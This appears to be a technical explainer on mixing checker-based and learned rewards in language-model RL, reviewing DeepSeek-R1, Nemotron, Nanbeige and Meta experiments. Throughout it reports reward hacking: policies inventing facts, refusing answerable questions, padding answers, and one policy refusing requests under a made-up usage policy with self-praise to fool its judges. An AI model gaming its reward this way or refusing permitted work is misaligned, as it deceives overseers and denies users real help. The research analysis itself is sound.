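# Mixing Verifiable and Learned Rewards Throughout RL Training Instead of Staging Them

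## Checkers, learned rewards and the question of when to use each

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a language model on its own answers. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a scorer gives each one a number, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers do this after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus, and usually after supervised fine-tuning, in which it imitates example answers. The model being trained is usually called the policy, and an answer sampled from it is called a rollout.

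Rewards come from two kinds of scorer. A checker is a program that applies a fixed test, such as comparing an answer with a reference, and its score is a verifiable reward. A learned reward comes from another trained model that judges the answer. Checkers are hard to fool, but they only work where an answer has a testable result. Even there, they usually capture a narrow notion of quality, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) points out. Learned rewards can score helpfulness, tone and style, but they contain errors, and a policy that trains on them for long enough tends to exploit those errors. Some developers therefore use the two in separate phases of training (staging), with the learned reward in a short last phase. Others use both together from start to finish (mixing).

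### One training step

Lambert, in *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of his online textbook, gives a prompt that asks for the sum of the prime numbers below 20. Suppose that the policy samples four rollouts, and that the first and third end in the right answer, 77. The checker extracts the final number from each rollout, compares it with 77 and returns 1, 0, 1, 0. (For a coding prompt it would run unit tests instead. A function for Fibonacci numbers has to return 0, 1 and 55 for the inputs 0, 1 and 10, and some setups give part marks for passing some of the tests.)

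A score of 1 means little until one knows how the other rollouts did. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, turns each score into an advantage by comparing it with the rest of its group:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

The mean of 1, 0, 1, 0 is 0.5. Every score is 0.5 from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5, and the four advantages are +1, −1, +1, −1. Some software divides by one less than the group size when computing the standard deviation, which makes it 0.58 here and the advantages ±0.87. A course from Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, uses this method for eight answers, half of them right, and gets ±0.94.

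The optimiser then slightly raises the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in the first and third rollouts and slightly lowers it for every token in the other two. Clipping limits how much changing a token's probability can improve the objective in a single update. A penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have drifted from those of a reference model, keeps the policy near its starting point. The loop then repeats with new prompts.

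If all four rollouts get the same score, every advantage is zero and the reward doesn't change the model. With right-or-wrong scores, the model learns the most from an evenly split group, according to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. The absolute size of the scores doesn't affect the advantages. Scores of 0.51, 0.50, 0.51, 0.50 from a learned judge produce the same +1 and −1 as evenly split verdicts from the checker, so a tiny and perhaps meaningless difference between the judge's scores can drive as strong an update as the difference between right and wrong.

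### Reward models, generative judges and rubrics

A reward model is the oldest of the learned rewards in this story. Its training data are pairs of answers to one prompt, with a label for the preferred one. Liu, Shi and Sun take an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human preferences: asked who the South African president was, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that such things change, and the second answer won. The standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that the probability of such a preference depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores:

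P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the preferences in the data as probable as possible under this formula. In practice, developers build the reward model by replacing the output layer of a pretrained language model with one that produces a single number. Adding 10 to every score would leave every probability unchanged, so the scores have no natural zero, and putting them on the same scale as a checker's 0 and 1 is a separate problem.

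A generative judge is a language model that writes out an assessment before it gives a verdict. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) train such "thinking" judges alongside "answer-only" ones, which name the better of two stories straight away. Judges can also score one answer at a time. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) use judges that give each answer a whole number from 0 to 9. Writing before scoring takes so much compute that they needed as many machines to run their reasoning judges as to train the policy.

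With a rubric, the judge works through a list of criteria, often written for that one prompt, and marks each as met or unmet. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) computes the reward as the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all the criteria. If three criteria weigh 5, 3 and 2 and the answer meets the first and last, it earns 0.7. A model still decides whether each criterion is met, so this is a learned reward with a learned reward's errors, even though the arithmetic resembles a checker's. Many criteria in large rubric collections are also generic ("well-organized"), so a superficial trick that satisfies one of them raises the reward on every prompt where that criterion recurs.

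### Why an accurate judge can fail

Developers commonly test a judge by counting how often it agrees with the labels on a fixed set of answers written by people or other models. This gives the judge's average accuracy on those answers, whereas RL searches for the answers that the judge scores highest. The learned score can be treated as true quality plus an error. An answer can score well because it is good or because the error is large and in its favour, and the optimiser cannot separate the two. As training proceeds, the policy also produces answers that were rare or absent in the judge's training data, where nobody has measured the judge's accuracy. Exploitation is the part of a gain in learned reward that comes from such errors and not from better answers.

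Some errors in a judge's scores do no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a judge that adds the same constant to every score. Its ranking is still perfect, so picking the top answer works as well as before. Random noise is worse, though not disastrous. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) show that if quality and noise are independent and normally distributed, the gain in score divides between them in proportion to their variances. With equal variances, an answer that scores two points above average is on average one point better, so true quality still rises, but half as fast as the score. Quality falls only if the error grows in the direction in which the policy moves. They use length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the judge's training data, the judge rewards length without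 limit, even after more words stop helping.

Gao and his co-authors, then at OpenAI, were the first to measure the whole curve with care. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so a large reward model of 6 billion parameters played the part of the humans. Its preferences on 100,000 pairs served to train and test much smaller "proxy" reward models, and the policy then trained against a proxy while the large "gold" model kept score. The gold score rose, peaked and fell as the proxy score went on climbing. For RL they fitted

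R(d) = d (α − β log d)

where R is the gain in gold score and d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at log d = α/β − 1, about 37% of the distance at which the formula has the whole gain gone. Larger reward models had a smaller β, which pushes the peak outward and upward. A larger policy, in the two sizes they tried, exploited the proxy about as much as a smaller one.

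That result came from GPT-3-era models and scalar scores. Yang and colleagues found the same pattern in August 2026 with rubrics and a generative judge. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, on medical prompts and graded it every 20 steps on a separate benchmark of health questions. The score from a second, stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

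True quality does not always fall. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small policies with a KL penalty and measured true quality with a gold score from two larger reward models. The gold score levelled off instead of collapsing, but by the end, 41% to 66% of the gain in proxy score was not matched by a gain in gold score. They credit the penalty for the plateau, and Gao and colleagues had earlier found that a KL penalty acts much like stopping the run early. However, a penalty does not always prevent a decline. Liu, Yu and colleagues added one to runs with non-reasoning judges, and quality still declined.

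A judge's accuracy on a fixed test is a poor guide to how a policy trained against it will turn out. Wang and colleagues matched two reward models at 79.8% accuracy, one built on Qwen and one on Llama, and policies exploited them in opposite ways. Policies trained against the first invented details about nonexistent studies, towns and companies in 97–100% of test questions, up from 83–95%. Those trained against the second left 67–98% of plain factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead. In the experiments of Raychev and colleagues, thinking judges were more accurate than answer-only judges at every size, yet the answer-only judges produced the better policy in seven of eight matched settings. The reference there was itself a trained judge, and the two types differed in training method as well as format, so this is weak evidence about thinking itself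 but better evidence against choosing a judge by its test score. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) likewise reports that accuracy on RewardBench 2, a standard test for reward models, poorly predicts which model will produce the better policy. *RewardBench 2* (2025), which introduced the test, calls a good score a prerequisite for RL but not a sufficient one.

### Mixing, exposure and timing

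People use "mixing" in different senses. Here it has the broad sense of a schedule in which verifiable and learned rewards both shape the policy in the same phase. The two rewards can be applied by routing or as a composite. Reward routing sends each prompt to one scorer, so a sum of primes goes to the checker, a request for a poem goes to the judge, and no answer gets both scores. A composite reward combines both scores for the same answer, for instance as a weighted sum, so a program might earn one part of its reward for passing its tests and another for readability. Either method can also be used within a single late stage of a staged run, so the choice between them doesn't determine whether the rewards are mixed throughout training.

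Schedules differ in exposure and timing, which are easy to confuse. Exposure is how much of the training the learned reward drives, counted in judged prompts or in updates, and timing is when in the run that exposure occurs. Suppose a staged run has 1,000 updates of 100 prompts each, with a checker for the first 800 updates and a judge for the last 200. The policy sees 20,000 judged prompts. A mixed run of the same length that sends half of every batch to the judge has 50,000, spread evenly. If the second policy exploits its judge more, the extra 30,000 prompts may be the whole explanation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of staging. A fair test of timing would send 20 prompts per batch to the judge in the mixed run, so that both runs have 20,000. To test exposure fairly, the number of judged prompts would change while their timing stayed the same. The developers of the reasoning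 model DeepSeek-R1 used reward models both late and briefly, so its schedule alone cannot show which of the two mattered.

Published runs show how much the amount of exposure to a learned judge can matter. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), the policy over-optimised a scalar reward model within 200 steps. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the second judge's score peaked near step 240. They compared all their runs over the same 600 steps because exploitation grows with training time. In one of Wang and colleagues' runs, the gold score peaked at step 370. Steps differ in size between laboratories, so these figures can't be used to rank the judges. Even the number of judged prompts is only a rough measure of exposure, because the learning rate, the KL penalty and the judge's weight in a composite reward all change how much each prompt affects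 the policy.

### How to detect exploitation

The most common method is to use a second judge that plays no part in training. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to compare a policy's answers with those of the model it started from, and found that the win rate fell while the reward rose. Yang and colleagues used their second judge only for periodic tests, because it cost 20 times as much as the first. They disregarded the size of the gap between the two judges' scores, because one judge may simply be stricter. Divergence over time does matter, because a fixed bias in either judge cannot make one score fall while the other rises.

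The weak point is that a policy may fool both judges, as Liu, Yu and colleagues found. When they trained policies against reasoning judges, the scores from both the training judge and the much larger gold judge rose slowly at first, then very fast after 700 to 1,000 steps. The researchers read the answers of one such policy, built on the small open model Llama-3.1-8B, and found that it refused the request, invented a usage policy that forbade it, and appended a note praising the refusal. The trick also worked on a public benchmark with a different judge, where the policy beat the baseline model in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons. The researchers would have missed the trick if they had stopped at step 600, and would have reported a success if they had not read the outputs.

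Human raters are in principle the right remedy where human preference is the target, but they are slow and expensive, which is why Gao and colleagues replaced them with a model. Raters also make the same kind of mistake as the judges, sometimes choosing an answer that only looks right. Fu and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which language models learned to mislead people during RL.

The remaining method uses checkers to test whether accuracy on questions with known answers falls as the learned reward rises, so the result doesn't depend on a judge's taste. *Better Call Reward* (2026) tracks a legal-reasoning model in this way. Between steps 15 and 45, the model's proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while its accuracy on 84 held-out questions dropped from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, on a larger set of 320 questions, 141 answers had changed from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to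 right, and the answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon. Wang and colleagues found a larger drop with a known reward model. The Llama policy trained against the Llama reward model went from 35% correct on plain factual questions to 2%.

Such a benchmark only detects damage that affects checkable tasks, and a policy's responses can become padded and flattering without its arithmetic score falling. This problem is worse in mixed runs because the checker's rewards also train the policy on mathematics and code throughout. That training can maintain or raise its scores in those areas while the policy exploits the judge on everything else.

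## The case for bringing in reward models late and briefly

A policy needs time to find a reward model's errors, so one protection is to train against the reward model only briefly. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes the Chinese company DeepSeek's best-known reasoning model, takes this position. It argues that large-scale RL works only if the reward is reliable. DeepSeek trusts checkers for mathematics, code and logic puzzles to supply such a reward for thousands of steps. A reward model becomes easier to exploit as training goes on, and retraining it along the way would take a lot of compute and complicate the pipeline. For writing and other tasks without a dependable checker, DeepSeek therefore relied on supervised examples and ran RL for only hundreds of steps. The company lists this as a limitation and hopes that a more robust reward model will remove it.

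Other developers share the premise. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) gives the danger of exploitation as the reason for replacing scalar reward models with checkers. The developers of the language model Mellum 2 went further and used no reward model. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that a program could check the answer to every prompt in their RL data, so they had no reason to risk a reward model whose noise might dominate the updates.

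That option suits a developer whose tasks all have checkable answers. DeepSeek tried it with R1-Zero, a precursor of R1 that trained for 10,400 steps on rule-based rewards alone. R1-Zero solved 77.9% of the problems in AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, which is close to R1's final score. However, its reasoning was hard to read and switched between English and Chinese, and it was weak at writing and open-ended questions. DeepSeek intended R1 to fix these problems and needed a learned reward to do so.

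### DeepSeek-R1's schedule

After pretraining, R1 went through four phases. DeepSeek first fine-tuned the model on thousands of examples of readable reasoning, then ran RL on reasoning problems with rule-based rewards. Next, it fine-tuned the model again on about 800,000 examples that included writing and general questions. The last phase was a second RL stage of 1,700 steps, the first 1,300 of which used only rule-based rewards. DeepSeek added general prompts and reward models only for the final 400 steps, because more steps with a preference reward "may lead to reward hacking", meaning exploitation of the reward.

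They write the reward for this stage as a sum:

reward = reasoning reward + general reward + language reward

The reasoning reward comes from a checker. The general reward is a reward model's score plus a small rule-based reward for correct formatting. The language reward is the share of words in the model's reasoning that belong to the target language. It discourages the language-switching seen in R1-Zero but slightly lowers performance.

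The sum routes each prompt to either the checker or the reward model, though it looks like a composite reward. DeepSeek used rules for reasoning prompts and reward models for general prompts, so each prompt's reward lacks either the first or the second term. Only the language term applies to both kinds of prompt. Under GRPO, the checker's and the reward model's scores also don't need a common scale.

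General prompts were divided again, between a helpfulness model and a safety model. The researchers trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of answers, using preferences from DeepSeek-V3, the company's earlier general-purpose model, rather than people. DeepSeek-V3 compared each pair four times, with the order of the answers randomised to offset position bias. The researchers averaged the four judgments and kept only pairs with a clear winner. They also made sure that preferred and rejected answers were of comparable length across the dataset, which guards against the length bias that Gao and colleagues used as their example. During RL, the helpfulness model scores only the final answer, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning before it.

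The safety model learned from 106,000 answers labeled "safe" or "unsafe". It scores one answer at a time and evaluates both the reasoning and the final answer, because harmful content can appear in either.

### The evidence of exploitation

DeepSeek supports its warning with a single appendix figure from a run that used the helpfulness model. The reward climbs while the policy's success rate on programming-contest problems from Codeforces declines. The supplement to the *Nature* version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, includes the same plot with readable axes. It covers about 700 steps. The reward axis runs from 3 to 5 and the success-rate axis from 28% to 36%, so the decline is at most about eight percentage points.

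This is a warning sign, but the evidence is weak. DeepSeek doesn't identify the policy in the plot or give the mix of prompts, and it shows no comparison run without the reward model. The mix matters because, if the run contained only general prompts, the policy went 700 steps without training on code and may have lost some of its coding skill for that reason. That loss would result from training on the reward model alone, and adding checkable prompts might prevent it. A coding benchmark also can't measure whether the answers to the general prompts got better or only scored higher with the reward model.

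The figure also doesn't show why 400 steps was the right choice. DeepSeek reports no runs with 200 or 800 steps of preference reward in the final recipe, so 400 is best read as a cautious setting that worked, not a measured threshold.

### Scores before and after

DeepSeek published scores from before and after each of R1's two RL stages. AlpacaEval 2.0 and ArenaHard test open-ended answers, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. IF-Eval tests whether an answer follows explicit instructions about its form.

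| Benchmark | Before first stage | After first stage | Before second stage | After second stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| IF-Eval | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Codeforces rating | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |

In the second stage, AlpacaEval rose by 25.5 points and ArenaHard by 16.7, while AIME rose by only 1.7. This is the best result supporters of the late schedule could hope for, with large gains in what users like and no loss in mathematics. The Codeforces rating even rose by 283 points, although coding performance had declined in the appendix run.

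These scores don't show how much the final 400 steps contributed, because DeepSeek gives no scores for the model after the 1,300 rule-based steps that preceded them. The first stage, which used only rules, raised AlpacaEval by 5.7 points and lowered ArenaHard by 3.8, so rules alone probably don't explain the later jump on these benchmarks. But the second stage started from a different model, and its final 400 steps introduced general prompts and reward models at the same time. The gain on Codeforces could have come mostly from the rule-based steps.

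The size of the preference gains is also uncertain. DeepSeek-V3 used ArenaHard's prompt format to label the pairs for the helpfulness reward model. R1 was therefore trained with rewards from a model that had learned from ArenaHard-style verdicts, which may have inflated its very strong results on ArenaHard. The benchmark used a different language model as its judge, which reduces this concern, but Liu, Yu and colleagues found that the same trick can fool several judges. Human votes are better evidence. A week after its release, R1 shared first place with OpenAI's o1 and a Gemini model on Chatbot Arena, where people compare anonymous models, in a ranking that corrects for style. But without votes on the model from before the second stage, we can't tell how much the reward models contributed to that result.

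### A limit on exposure, not on timing

The final 400 steps combined preference rewards with verifiable ones. DeepSeek describes the second stage's training data as a mixture of reasoning and general prompts, and the reward formula covers both kinds in one batch. In Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* (2025), written the day after R1's release, Lambert also read the last stage as a mix of verifiable and preference prompts. R1 was therefore staged in that it introduced reward models late, but it mixed the two kinds of reward from then on.

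DeepSeek's warning is about how many training steps use a preference reward, not when in the run they occur. A schedule that spread the same amount of exposure evenly across the run would be equally consistent with it.

DeepSeek gives a figure of 32 prompts a step for the first RL stage and reports that the second kept most of the same settings. It doesn't give the share of prompts that went to the reward models. Lambert listed the right balance among the open questions in January 2025, and it remained unpublished even after DeepSeek had added technical details in response to peer review, a change reported in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. The pool of RL prompts suggests about half. It held roughly 80,000 checkable prompts, 66,000 for helpfulness and 12,000 for harmlessness. On that assumption:

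400 steps × 32 prompts × ½ = 6,400 judged prompts

6,400 judged prompts / 1,700 steps ≈ 3.8 judged prompts per step

A mixed run could therefore send about four of its 32 prompts to a reward model at every step and end with the same exposure as R1. If R1 sent only a quarter of its prompts to reward models in the final 400 steps, the equivalent is about two prompts a step, and if it sent all of them, about seven and a half. A run that sent half of every batch to reward models from the start would reach 27,200 judged prompts, more than four times as many as the run with four prompts a step. DeepSeek's warning is a reason to avoid the larger exposure, but not the run with four prompts a step, which DeepSeek doesn't report having tried.

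Equal exposure to the reward models would not guarantee equal results, because timing can matter in at least three ways. The first involves the KL penalty. In the first stage, DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps, and after each replacement the penalty no longer counted earlier drift. If the second stage kept this setting, one replacement fell within the final 400 steps, at step 1,600. Spreading the reward models across the whole stage would expose them to four replacements, so the penalty would limit total drift less while they were in use.

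Timing may also affect the reward model's accuracy. In a spread schedule, a fixed reward model scores answers from a policy that changes over all 1,700 steps. In the late schedule, most of that change has already happened on reasoning tasks before the reward model is introduced. This would favour a late start if the reward model was trained on answers like those of the nearly finished policy, and an early start if it was trained on answers like those of the policy before RL.

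The last argument is durability. ArenaHard scores fell during R1's first, rules-only stage, which suggests that long training on checkable tasks can erode qualities that users like. Reward models used at the end can restore those qualities, with no later stage to undo the gains. This counts against using reward models only at the start, but it is a much weaker argument against a spread schedule, which also uses them up to the last step.

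### Later pipelines with preference training last

R1's order became common. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL for language models, describes a similar sequence for Alibaba's Qwen3: fine-tuning on long reasoning, RL on verifiable tasks, a stage that fuses different abilities, and then general RL. But developers who end with preference training don't always do so for DeepSeek's reason.

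*Nanbeige4-3B Technical Report* (2025), from a laboratory at the Chinese recruitment company Boss Zhipin, describes a 3-billion-parameter model trained in three RL stages. The first covered mathematics and science and used a verifier that can run Python to check whether two expressions are equal. The second covered coding and rewarded passing all the tests. The third covered creative writing, role-play and similar tasks and used a reward model. Before each stage, the researchers sampled 16 answers per question from the current model and kept only the questions it got right between 10% and 90% of the time.

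They separated the stages because joint training slowed progress in some domains. When they trained on advanced mathematics and competitive programming together, the model improved more in mathematics than in programming. This is an argument against mixing two kinds of checkable task, but it doesn't bear directly on whether a reward model should come last.

Concern about exploitation did influence their choice of judge. They considered general-purpose language models too easy to exploit and too slow, since these often write at length before giving a verdict. They instead trained a pairwise reward model that needs only a few tokens. It compares each rollout with a reference answer from a stronger model, and its preference becomes the reward. They describe it as strongly resistant to exploitation but report no test of this. They also removed the KL penalty from all three stages and don't give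 the length of the last one, so it is unknown how exposed that stage was to exploitation.

NVIDIA reached nearly the opposite view of joint training. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a model with 120 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active at a time. Its main RL stage trained on 21 environments together, including mathematics, code, safety, chat and tool use, with 256 prompts per step. The paper reports that this produced stable gains, whereas training on a single environment caused severe losses on other benchmarks. Both findings may be right. Nanbeige's researchers worried about slow progress in the harder of two domains, while NVIDIA's worried about losing abilities outside the domain being trained, and the models differ about fortyfold in total size.

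A separate stage for software engineering came next. The policy works as an agent inside a code repository, and the reward depends on whether its patch passes the tests. NVIDIA kept this stage separate because its rollouts take much longer and need longer contexts, so they would hold up a batch of shorter tasks. The final stage was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses a reward learned from human preferences. It aimed to improve instruction-following, robustness and the general quality of interaction. The reward came from a generative reward model that was initialized from a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters and trained on human preference data. The reward model also follows written principles, which let NVIDIA steer the policy's behaviour on topics such as safety and its own identity.

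Nemotron 3 Super's last stage is preference training, but NVIDIA also used the generative reward model throughout the earlier joint stage, which it had not done with the smaller Nemotron 3 Nano before it. R1 had little exposure to reward models because they were introduced late, whereas Nemotron 3 Super had been exposed to one since the start of RL and its last stage added more. NVIDIA justifies that stage by the quality of the result, not the danger of exploitation, and gives no scores for a version without it.

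Two of the three developers have since changed their approach. The Nanbeige team put reward-model training before coding in *Nanbeige4.1-3B* (2026), partly to stop the fine-tuned model from repeating itself, and again ran it first in *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026). DeepSeek merged its RL stages into one for DeepSeek-V3.2, and for DeepSeek-V4 it trained separate specialists and distilled them into a single model.

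## The case for one run that scores each prompt by its own kind of reward

A policy tends to lose skills that it stops practising, so a staged run puts whatever it trained earlier at risk, whether that is mathematics or the qualities that users like. With reward routing, mathematics and preference prompts both appear throughout the run, and each goes to the scorer that suits it, so the developer doesn't have to choose which to train last. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) gives forgetting as a reason for merging the company's RL stages into one.

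### From prompt to update

Routing adds one decision to an ordinary training step, which is the choice of scorer for each prompt. That choice depends on a label the developer gives the prompt before the run. The label often comes with the dataset. For example, a whole collection of competition problems with reference answers can go to a checker. In *The Perfect Blend*, Xu, Helenowski and colleagues (2024) also suggest giving a language model definitions of the categories and having it sort the prompts.

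At each step, the training program draws a batch that might include a sum of primes and a request for a poem, and the policy writes four rollouts for each. The checker scores the answers to the sum, and the judge scores the poems. The program then computes advantages within each group of four, so it never compares a poem's score with the score of an answer to the sum. The optimiser combines the advantages from all the groups into one update of the policy's weights.

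The judge's share of the batch can differ from its share of the update. A group of answers contributes nothing to the update when all its scores are the same, which happens often with right-or-wrong scores but rarely with a reward model's fine-grained scores. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, had to skip about half of the mathematics prompts in each batch because the policy's answers to each were all right or all wrong. They compensated by using 100,000 mathematics prompts and only 50,000 chat prompts. Without such a correction, a batch with 16 prompts of each kind would have 8 useful mathematics groups and 16 judged ones, and the judge would supply two-thirds of the groups that change the policy. A developer who wants to limit the judge's influence should measure its share of the groups that change the policy.

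### Meta's mixture of judges

Routing by task predates R1. Developers with several reward models used to combine them in a weighted sum, using the same weights for every prompt. Xu and colleagues, at Meta, objected that no single set of weights suits all prompts. A reward that is 90% helpfulness and 10% harmlessness may work well for safe questions but still encourage risky answers to dangerous ones.

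Constrained generative policy optimisation (CGPO) sorts prompts into tasks that don't overlap. The experiments used five: general chat, instruction following, mathematics and code, engagement, and harmful intent. Each task has its own judges and optimiser settings and uses the reward model that suits it best, though tasks can share one. CGPO computes a gradient for each task and sums them using preset weights.

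With routing, a developer can use separate settings to restrict the policy where the reward is unreliable without restricting it as much on mathematics. CGPO gives mathematics and coding more rollouts per prompt and a loose limit on KL divergence, because they have precise judges and need a lot of exploration. General chat gets fewer rollouts and a stricter limit. *DeepSeek-V3.2* later reported similarly that different domains benefit from different strengths of KL penalty, and that mathematics can do better with a weak penalty or none.

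In CGPO, a reward model scores each mathematics answer, and a rule-based judge sets the reward to zero if the answer is wrong. This is a composite reward inside a routed system. The researchers added the rule because reward models sometimes gave high scores to wrong solutions. In general chat, reward models could also favour needless refusals, so a language model checks for those.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 70B with CGPO and with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then a standard RL algorithm. PPO's scores on two coding benchmarks fell sharply after a certain number of steps, while CGPO's kept improving. CGPO also finished 12.5% ahead of PPO on Arena-Hard and 7.4% ahead on AlpacaEval 2.0. These results support CGPO as a whole, but it changed the judges, the reward scaling and the optimiser as well as the routing, so we can't tell from them how much the routing contributed.

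### Joint training against training on one reward

Lanchantin and colleagues, also at Meta, ran a cleaner test on a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their mathematics problems came from NuminaMath, a public collection, and a checker compared each answer with a reference. Their chat prompts came from WildChat, which contains real conversations with ChatGPT, and an off-the-shelf reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scored the answers. They trained one policy on mathematics, one on chat, one on batches that combined both, and two on one task after the other.

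All of these runs used online direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead of GRPO. At each step, the policy generates new answers to a prompt, and the program picks a better and a worse one. For mathematics, these are a random right answer and a random wrong one, and for chat, the answers with the highest and lowest scores. DPO then raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one.

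MATH500 and AMC23 measure accuracy on mathematics problems. For AlpacaEval, which corrects for answer length, and ArenaHard, GPT-4o was the judge.

| Training | MATH500 | AMC23 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | ArenaHard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 47.4 | 23.7 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Mathematics only | 58.7 | 32.9 | 36.2 | 34.9 |
| Chat only | 35.0 | 15.0 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| Both together | 57.3 | 31.7 | 65.6 | 57.1 |
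| Chat, then mathematics | 54.7 | 30.4 | 71.9 | 62.3 |
| Mathematics, then chat | 33.3 | 13.2 | 78.8 | 61.2 |

Training on chat alone lowered the policy's MATH500 score by 12.4 points. Adding mathematics to the same batches raised the score by 9.9 points, to within the margin of error of the mathematics-only run. This is close to the comparison missing from DeepSeek's appendix, and it shows that checkable prompts can prevent a loss of skill even while a reward model is in use.

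The joint run also did better on chat than the chat-only run. The difference on AlpacaEval is small enough to be chance, but the 6.7-point lead on ArenaHard is probably real. The researchers suspect the joint run scored higher because both benchmarks include some mathematics and coding questions. If so, the joint policy may have become more accurate on those questions without becoming better at conversation.

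The staged runs complicate the case for mixing. Both beat the joint run on the two chat benchmarks, and the one that finished with mathematics scored only a few points lower on MATH500. But the runs used different amounts of chat data, so their scores don't show the effect of the schedule alone.

The table also does not show how safe a long joint run would be. For each run, the researchers kept the checkpoint with the best average reward on validation questions, so the table would not show a later decline. They did see exploitation in their chat training, where answers grew longer over time because the reward model scored longer answers higher. They corrected for length when they chose the checkpoint but left the reward unchanged.

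### DeepSeek-V3.2's merged stage

DeepSeek had limited R1's training with reward models to 400 steps. For V3.2, released in 2025, it merged training on reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences into a single RL stage that lasted thousands of steps. In agent tasks, the model uses tools such as a search engine over many turns. Responses to reasoning and agent prompts received a rule-based reward for the outcome, a length penalty and a reward for keeping to one language. A generative judge scored responses to general prompts, using a separate rubric for each prompt.

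*DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that the merged stage balances performance across domains and avoids the catastrophic forgetting common in multi-stage training. The switch to rubrics may matter as much as merging the stages, since R1's warning was about reward models trained on preferences. However, DeepSeek reports no measurement of exploitation in V3.2, so it is unclear whether rubrics are more robust.

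V3.2 mixes its rewards throughout the final model's RL, but it also relies on separate training before that stage. DeepSeek first trained a specialist for each of six domains, including mathematics, programming and agentic search, as well as models for writing and general questions. It trained each specialist with large-scale RL, then used the specialists to generate training data for the final model. A model fine-tuned on these data performed slightly worse than the specialists, and the merged RL stage eliminated the difference.

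DeepSeek spent the equivalent of more than 10% of the pretraining cost on this post-training and reports that V3.2 performed comparably to GPT-5. This is good evidence that a long merged stage can work at full scale, but weaker evidence that merging was better than staging, because DeepSeek doesn't report a staged version of the same model.

### The learned rewards in Nemotron 3 Ultra's "verifiable" stage

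NVIDIA gradually moved towards mixing the two kinds of reward. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes the company's first RL run on all environments at once, followed by a separate RLHF stage. For Nemotron 3 Super, NVIDIA added a generative judge to the joint stage. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a 550-billion-parameter model that also has a joint stage, covering mathematics, code, office work, search, safety, chat and several other kinds of task.

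NVIDIA calls this stage "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", but chat has no reference answer for a checker to use. The launch command in NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* developer guide loads three judges to do the scoring: a generative judge built on Ultra itself, a content-safety model with 4 billion parameters, and a general-purpose Qwen model. *Multi-Environment RLVR (Stages 1.1–1.3)*, NVIDIA's documentation for the previous model, Super, describes the roles of a similar set. The generative judge compares pairs of answers, the small model evaluates safety, and the Qwen model judges instruction-following and whether an answer is equivalent to the reference. The documentation also lists a KL penalty of zero, so Super's joint stage did not use one to restrain the policy on judged prompts.

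By the definitions used here, then, Ultra's stage mixes verifiable and learned rewards. The guide sets it at about 178 steps of 512 prompts, with 16 rollouts per prompt, which comes to:

178 steps × 512 prompts = 91,136 prompts

If only 7% of Ultra's prompts went to judges, it would match the 6,400 judged prompts estimated for R1. But R1's policy went through 400 updates with its reward models, more than twice as many as in Ultra's entire stage. Ultra could therefore have trained on more judged prompts than R1, but over fewer updates. These figures are approximate because NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra Training Recipe* says the public recipe doesn't fully reproduce the RL pipeline behind the released model.

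The joint stage improved scores on ten of the eleven benchmarks that *Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports by stage. IFBench, a test of instruction-following, rose from 62.3 to 78.4, and a customer-service test with tools rose from 55.7 to 82.7. The exception, a set of olympiad mathematics problems, fell slightly, from 85.1 to 84.5. The eleven benchmarks don't measure which answers people prefer in ordinary conversation, so they provide little evidence of what the chat judge achieved.

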